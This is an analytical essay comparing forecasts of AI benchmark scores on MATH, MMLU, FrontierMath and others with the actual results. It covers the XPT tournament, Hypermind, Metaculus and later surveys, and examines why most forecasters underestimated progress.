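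The record on MATH had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and another year at that pace would bring it to 85%. Progress on benchmarks tends to slow after a first big jump, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%.

He then listed ways to improve on Minerva, such as more training on mathematical text and a better way to choose among its answers than a majority vote. Given 256 attempts per problem, a smaller version of Minerva reached the right answer by sound reasoning at least once on at least 68% of the problems. Voting picked the right answer about 25 percentage points less often, so the model was already producing many correct answers that the vote did not select. Adding up the likely gains, he again arrived at 71%.

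He also allowed for the chance that nobody would improve on Minerva. Six leading language models had come out since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If releases come at random at that rate, the chance of a year with none is *e*^(−1.7), or 18%. Some laboratory might work on mathematics specifically, so he lowered the chance of no significant progress to 12%. He then raised his median from 71% to 73% because the Metaculus crowd was at 74%.

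For MMLU, he noticed that the two best models had different strengths. Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but of the 57 subjects, it scored only 54.9% on the 19 in science and mathematics, where Minerva scored 75.0%. A model that matched the better of the two on every subject would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57, or 6.7 points, over Chinchilla, for a score of 74.2%.

Hypermind forecasters gave a median of 72.5% for June 2023, below what two existing models could already achieve between them. Steinhardt said at the time that this seemed too low. The superforecasters' estimated median for June 2024 was less than three points above 74.2%.

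### Hypermind's two rounds

Ajeya Cotra summarized the first Hypermind round on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In mid-2021, the forecasters expected the record score on MATH to be about 13% in June 2022 and thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, but Minerva scored 50%. They expected 57% on MMLU, and the result was 68%.

The first MATH forecast was too low only because Google announced Minerva just in time for the 30 June 2022 cutoff. If the announcement had come two days later, the record on that date would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast would have been too high. The longer-range forecasts would still have been too low. The same forecasters expected 52% by June 2025, and Minerva nearly reached that three years early.

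The second round closed on 14 August 2022, a month after Steinhardt published his reasoning. On MATH, the forecasters' range was narrower than Steinhardt's and still included the result. On MMLU, the result was again far outside their range.

Low pay and restrictive software may have hurt Hypermind's forecasts. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for four years of questions, about $80 per person, and the software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. To test whether this mattered, Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong track record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH record in 2026, with no limit on the range. Minerva scored 50.3% four years before that date, which was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast, so better pay and software evidently weren't enough to prevent an underestimate.

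Hypermind's forecasters made large errors on the two benchmarks where language models set the records, but they came closer on two tests of computer vision. The June 2022 record for recognizing actions in videos was 75.3%, slightly above the forecast of 73.0%. The record for recognizing images that someone has altered to fool the system was 66.6%, below the forecast of 70.4%.

AI experts also underestimated progress. Planned Obsolescence cites a mid-2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers thought it would take years for AI to write a high-school history essay. ChatGPT could do it a few months later. In 2021, Steinhardt thought Hypermind's MATH forecasts were too aggressive. He spent the next year studying where the earlier forecasts had gone wrong, and his own forecasts were then close to the middle of the range, though this is only one person's record.

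### Steinhardt's early verdict on the tournament

In August 2023, Steinhardt compared the tournament's forecasts with the Metaculus crowd's current ones, because the crowd had a year's more information and had done well on the 2023 questions. The crowd's median forecasts for June 2024 were 88.9% on MATH and 90.2% on MMLU. He then used the crowd's forecasts to calculate the probability that the result would exceed each forecaster's 95th percentile. That probability should be about 5%.

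| Whose 95th percentile | Chance of passing it on MATH | Chance of passing it on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament's superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| Tournament's AI specialists | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | – |

He ranked Metaculus and himself first, about level, followed by the tournament's AI specialists, its superforecasters and then Hypermind.

The June 2024 scores passed none of these limits. The crowd's forecasts implied a 75% × 50%, or about 38%, chance of this if the two benchmarks were independent, and a higher chance if they were positively correlated. This result was therefore not very surprising, but the check made the tournament's forecasts look worse than they turned out to be. If the deadline had been six months later, the scores would have passed the superforecasters' limit on both benchmarks.

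Steinhardt's ranking of the two tournament groups matches the probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute later published. His ranking of himself above the specialists is harder to justify from the 2024 results, because his median forecast for MATH was less than a percentage point higher than theirs. He based it partly on his 95th percentile, which was 97.5% while theirs was 95%, and he credited his wider range to practice at calibration. Neither the record MATH score in June 2024 nor the one at the end of the year was high enough to test that difference. He was also the judge of any unclear results on the MATH question, an arrangement he had called "a bit sketchy".

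The Metaculus medians from August 2023 were about a point too high on both benchmarks. This doesn't show that Metaculus forecasters were better than the tournament's, because GPT-4 had been public for five months by then.

### When the Metaculus crowd expected too much

Crowd forecasts made after the tournament were often too high. The June MATH figures come from Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, and the MMLU figure from its *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*. The other two come from Barnett's MATH question and elifland's QuALITY question.

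| Question | Crowd median | Middle half of the forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2023 | 76.3 | 70.7–79.5 | 69.6 |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 86.6 | 85.6–87.9 | 86.4 |
| MATH, June 2024 | 91.1 | 88.5–92.9 | 87.8 |
| MATH, January 2025 | 95 | 92.9–97.1 | 94.8 |
| QuALITY, January 2025 | 80.6 | 71.4–89.3 | 69.7 |

The crowd was accurate on MMLU in 2023 and on MATH in January 2025, but both winning scores were probably public months before the deadline. On the other three questions, the result was below the middle half of the crowd's forecast. The largest miss was on QuALITY, where the crowd was 11 points too high and the tournament's superforecasters were too low by about the same amount.

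A benchmark record rises only when somebody publishes a better score, and hardly anyone was still submitting systems to QuALITY after 2022, when it was natural to expect every benchmark to rise quickly. elifland's question opened in February 2022, so the crowd already had a forecast when the tournament closed, but its last median could be very different.

### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's review of an AI Digest survey gives a newer comparison. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast five benchmark scores for the end of that year. The benchmarks included FrontierMath, which consists of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. Another, RE-Bench, consists of open-ended machine-learning problems and is scaled so that human experts score 1.

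| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The medians were too low on Cybench and OSWorld, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and almost exactly right on the other two. The forecasters judged their uncertainty well. On each benchmark, about 130 to 150 of them gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained it.

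The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, up from a previous record of 2%. Forecasts made before the announcement were well below the final result, and those made after it were somewhat above. The two errors nearly canceled out in the combined median.

Some of those later forecasters may have trusted the new score too much. It came from OpenAI's own testing, and the best score Epoch AI measured for o3 was 18.7%. The median forecast from 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) was 65.7%, 25 percentage points above the result.

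These forecasters were predicting only about a year ahead, compared with twenty months in the tournament, and they weren't a typical group. AI Digest recruited them mostly through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who held that view were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who didn't. Still, the group's overall optimism about AI progress may explain why its median forecasts weren't consistently too low like the tournament's.

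Even this group underestimated AI revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Cybench was unusual because some forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skill.

### Forecasts for 2026

By 2026, underestimates were common again. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. He judged that superforecasters and the public had been furthest off, AI experts had done better but were still too slow, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The tournament's superforecasters were also further off than its experts.

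Todd, a writer on AI, made some of the forecasts for a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In August 2025 he predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel did. The record was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition programming problems, by the end of 2026, but the record had passed 50% a year before that. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion in July.

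Todd gives two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a pace between the old and the new, but the faster pace continued. He also hadn't appreciated that at low scores a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects a score to gain the same number of points each year will forecast far too low if it is doubling.

Similarly, Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March her January forecast of the longest software task AI could complete already looked clearly too low.

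Scoring forecasts before their deadline exaggerates this pattern. A record can only rise, so a forecast can prove too low at any time but too high only at the deadline. Todd was writing in October, when some end-of-year forecasts could still have turned out to be too high. He thought his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies might be one of them.

The forecasts about mathematics need no such allowance. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

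## The arguments the forecasters gave in 2022

FRI asked each team to write a "rationale" summarizing the arguments its members had made for higher and lower forecasts. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* quotes nine teams' rationales on broad questions about AI, such as when an advanced system would appear and whether Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Most of the arguments are about the coming decades rather than exam scores in 2024, but they came from the same pool of forecasters, and the four settled questions are an early test of the reasoning.

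### Arguments for slow progress

Seven of the nine teams said that making existing models bigger might not be enough. One called current research "a dead end for AGI" and expected that something better would have to replace deep learning, the method of training large networks on large amounts of data.

| Argument for lower forecasts | How it fared on the four questions |
|---|---|
| AI needs a breakthrough, not just bigger models | Wrong on MMLU, where GPT-4's gain came mostly from scale. Closer to right on the Olympiad, where the winning models also used new methods, though still within deep learning |
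| Training data will run short | Wrong on mathematics. AlphaProof practised on millions of problems and learned from its own checked proofs |
| Skill at one task won't carry over to others | Wrong. Versions of GPT-4 set or shared all three benchmark scores |
| The last part of a problem takes most of the work | Right on MMLU after GPT-4. Wrong on MATH, which went from 88% to about 95% within months |
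| War, recession, regulation or attacks on AI systems will slow research | None of these stopped the records from rising |
| Researchers may not bother with a particular test | Right on QuALITY |

Two teams raised the point about researchers' priorities in response to the question on advanced AI, which required a system to learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. They pointed out that researchers might pick another game or have more important work to do. Similarly, laboratories mostly stopped submitting systems to QuALITY.

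Another team warned against relying on trend lines, because earlier machine learning methods had expanded what computers could do and then hit a limit, and nobody can tell during the fast phase where growth will slow. This is true, but it justifies a wide range better than a low median. MMLU scores did level off, but only after GPT-4 had passed the superforecasters' median forecast.

Much of the doubt was about general ability, which needn't have affected the exam forecasts. The advanced-AI question set four criteria: holding a two-hour conversation in which a determined judge can't tell the machine from a person, playing the Atari game, solving programming problems at the level of a job interview, and answering questions across many fields of knowledge. One team thought the programming and knowledge criteria were likely to be met sooner than the other two. MMLU tests knowledge across many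 fields, so a forecaster could think AGI was a lifetime away and still expect a high score, which means doubts about AGI don't justify the superforecasters' low median on MMLU.

### Arguments for fast progress

Teams that expected faster progress pointed out that AI researchers had recently reached milestones ahead of schedule. One noted that researchers in the field often define tasks that seem impossible and then achieve them within a decade or two. Another wrote that text and image models were already doing better than most people had imagined. The four benchmark results support both points.

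The teams also argued about whom to trust. Ajeya Cotra had recently moved her forecast of transformative AI closer, and the Metaculus median for an easier version of AGI had moved six years closer during 2022. One team thought it might be wise to defer to Metaculus because of its "solid track record of accuracy", though it suspected that Metaculus forecasters underestimated how hard it is for one system to do many things. Another team cited an argument that Metaculus forecasts were too optimistic about technology. Deferring to Metaculus would have worked well on MATH and MMLU.

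Several teams thought quantum computers might speed things up. None of the four results owed anything to them.

Later in the tournament, one forecaster wrote about MATH directly. They cited the first round of Steinhardt's forecasting project, which had badly underestimated the MATH record for June 2022, and rightly concluded, "So I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!"

A team answering the Bostrom question made a similar admission: "The majority of our team might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI." The team thought more computing power and data probably couldn't overcome some obstacles, but saw a fair chance that they could. So at least some participants saw the risk of forecasting too low, but the typical superforecaster's forecasts were still too low.

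### What discussion changed

The two groups' forecasts for MATH moved closer together. Nearly all of the change came from the superforecasters, probably in large part because they had learned about Minerva. Steinhardt reproduced both stages' forecasts for MATH and MMLU but remarked on a large change only for MATH, so the MMLU forecasts probably moved less.

On two of the longer-range questions, Hadshar reports how the spread of forecasts within each group changed over the tournament.

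| Question | Spread among superforecasters | Spread among AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | 38% narrower | 35% wider |
| Whether Bostrom affirms AGI | 42% narrower | 207% wider |

Only five specialists answered the question with the 207% figure, so one person's answer could have affected it greatly. For example, if five people answered 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, and the last then changed their answer to 95, the spread would nearly triple.

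The narrowing among the superforecasters is more informative because there were around thirty of them. They came to agree more closely with one another, but their final median date for advanced AI was 2060, compared with 2046 for the specialists. One outside commenter took this kind of convergence as a sign of groupthink. It could equally come from people sharing information and correcting each other's mistakes, and we can't tell which from the spread alone. Agreement didn't guarantee accuracy. After discussion, the experts lowered their forecasts for the cost of the largest training run towards the superforecasters' and ended up further from the truth.

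The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped for more persuasion, but it reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, called this failure to converge the most puzzling scientific question the tournament had raised.

Participants have offered their own explanations, which are anecdotal but fairly consistent. By the time superforecasters and experts met, they had been participating for months, and they did not have to post in the forum. One participant wondered whether being put in teams had made people stubborn on their team's behalf. Another said they had often changed their mind in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls instead.

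### Distrust of AI hype

Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, recalled that many of the others suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He found this understandable, since anyone who followed AI through headlines would have seen 75 years of overstatement, with human-level machines always about 30 years away. He couldn't get the sceptics to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who couldn't see how an AI could ever understand cause and effect until he pointed them to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

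McCluskey had a low opinion of the other side of the argument. A participant on that side had an equally low opinion of McCluskey's, and thought most people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning.

The written rationales support McCluskey's account. One team wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism" and that readers should be skeptical of their predictions. Others cited failed predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Another team cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that expectations were too aggressive and that even the best systems were still highly specialized.

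But the superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts sharply when Minerva's score became known, so they weren't dismissing all AI news as hype. They seem to have doubted that such jumps would continue. Distrust of AI experts may explain some of the gap between the two groups, but it doesn't explain why the experts were wrong too.

### Too little time on each question

McCluskey thought participants' efforts to persuade each other were spread too thinly across the 59 questions he counted. FRI had asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He also thought the discussion went on too long and gained little after the first couple of weeks.

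Another participant put a lot of thought into the first round of forecasts but lost interest when nobody on the team, themselves included, started a discussion.

There is better evidence of haste in the survey that FRI ran after the tournament. It asked for the chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, and separately for the chance of such growth by 2100 from any cause. The second chance can't be lower than the first. Yet the AI specialists' median was 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100, Hadshar reports, and the superforecasters' was 3.8% and 3%. If every member of a group had answered consistently, its medians couldn't have come out that way round. (The survey was unpaid, so people may have taken less care over it than over the tournament.)

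The specialists were the less consistent group here, though, and they did better on all four settled questions. Haste can explain noisy forecasts, but it doesn't obviously explain why most were too low. A good benchmark forecast also wouldn't have taken long, since Steinhardt's took an hour of discussion and extending the trend takes a minute.

The Forecasting Research Institute later tested whether more time would settle the larger disagreement over AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people with opposing views looked for the questions that would most change their minds. The worried group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The estimates differed by a factor of more than 160 after much more focused work, although this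 question is far harder to settle than a test score.

### Loose selection of superforecasters

Some participants doubted that all the superforecasters deserved the title. One believed FRI had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster. This participant described a teammate who believed humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world, and estimated that only about a third of the group joined the discussion. Another participant saw people give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050. One forecaster gave a number below 100 when asked how many humans would ever live in the future.

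It is hard to know from these stories how common such answers were or whether the people who gave them were superforecasters. The commenter who felt misclassified was guessing about FRI's records. FRI requires superforecasters to have a record of accuracy in Good Judgment Project tournaments, and the commenter said they had no such record.

A few absurd answers also have little effect on a median. If three of thirty forecasters give absurdly low scores, the median moves down only one and a half places among the 27 serious answers. It would take many weak forecasters to produce a 12-point error on MMLU. They should then have done badly on other subjects too, but the forecasters did not do badly across the 38 settled questions.

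### Few AI specialists in the teams

FRI classified 32 of the experts it recruited as AI specialists, but only nine of them forecast the date of advanced AI. That is about one for each of the nine teams Hadshar quotes, and one rationale refers to "the team's AI expert". Five to seven of them answered the questions about spending and algorithms in *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*. A biology expert recalled having little to contribute on AI and going with everyone else's predictions.

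With so few specialists, one persuasive person could have set a team's view, and some teams may have had nobody to explain why Minerva mattered. This is probably part of why the superforecasters' initial MATH forecasts were so low.

This explanation is less convincing for the final stage, when every team could see the others' forecasts. Even without a specialist at hand, the superforecasters could see that specialists expected higher scores. They had also seen surveys of AI researchers, and the Metaculus forecasts were public. One commenter on FRI's results pointed out that greater expertise explains why the specialists might be right, but not why the superforecasters were unconvinced by them. More specialists might have supplied more arguments, but the tournament's record on persuasion doesn't suggest that more arguments would have been enough to persuade the superforecasters.

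### Forecasts closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4

Later forecasters, who had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, did better on most of the 2025 benchmarks that Epoch AI reviewed, though they weren't looking as far ahead.

But GPT-4 wasn't a complete surprise. One team cited "the rumored upcoming advances of GPT-4" in its rationale and reasoned that a machine might pass the conversation test within a decade if language models kept improving as they had from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The Metaculus crowd's July 2022 forecast for MMLU was almost exactly right, though its members probably knew no more about GPT-4 than the tournament's superforecasters did in October. The release of GPT-4 was a large part of what the forecasters failed to predict, so not having seen it only partly excuses their error.

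Seeing the new models doesn't seem to have changed the sceptics' broader views much either. FRI's post-tournament survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so some respondents had already used ChatGPT. The superforecasters' median forecast was a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The sceptics in FRI's later project gave their 0.12% estimate in spring 2023, after GPT-4's release.

### Ranges drawn too narrowly

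Steinhardt thought most novice forecasters underestimate how wide a forecast range has to be. This mattered little for the benchmarks, because the results stayed within both groups' 95th percentiles, as far as those are known.

The superforecasters' median for MMLU, an estimated 77%, was too low for a wider range to fix their forecast. They would have needed a bell curve more than twice as wide to give the actual result the 25% chance that the specialists gave it. The 95th percentile of that curve would be about 106%, an impossible exam score.

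The width of the forecast range mattered more on the Olympiad. The curve fitted to the superforecasters' forecasts has a 5th percentile of about 2026 and a 95th of about 2065. Keeping the median at 2035 but widening that range to between late 2024 and about 2098 would have raised the probability they gave to a gold medal by July 2025 from 2.3% to 8.6%, matching the specialists.
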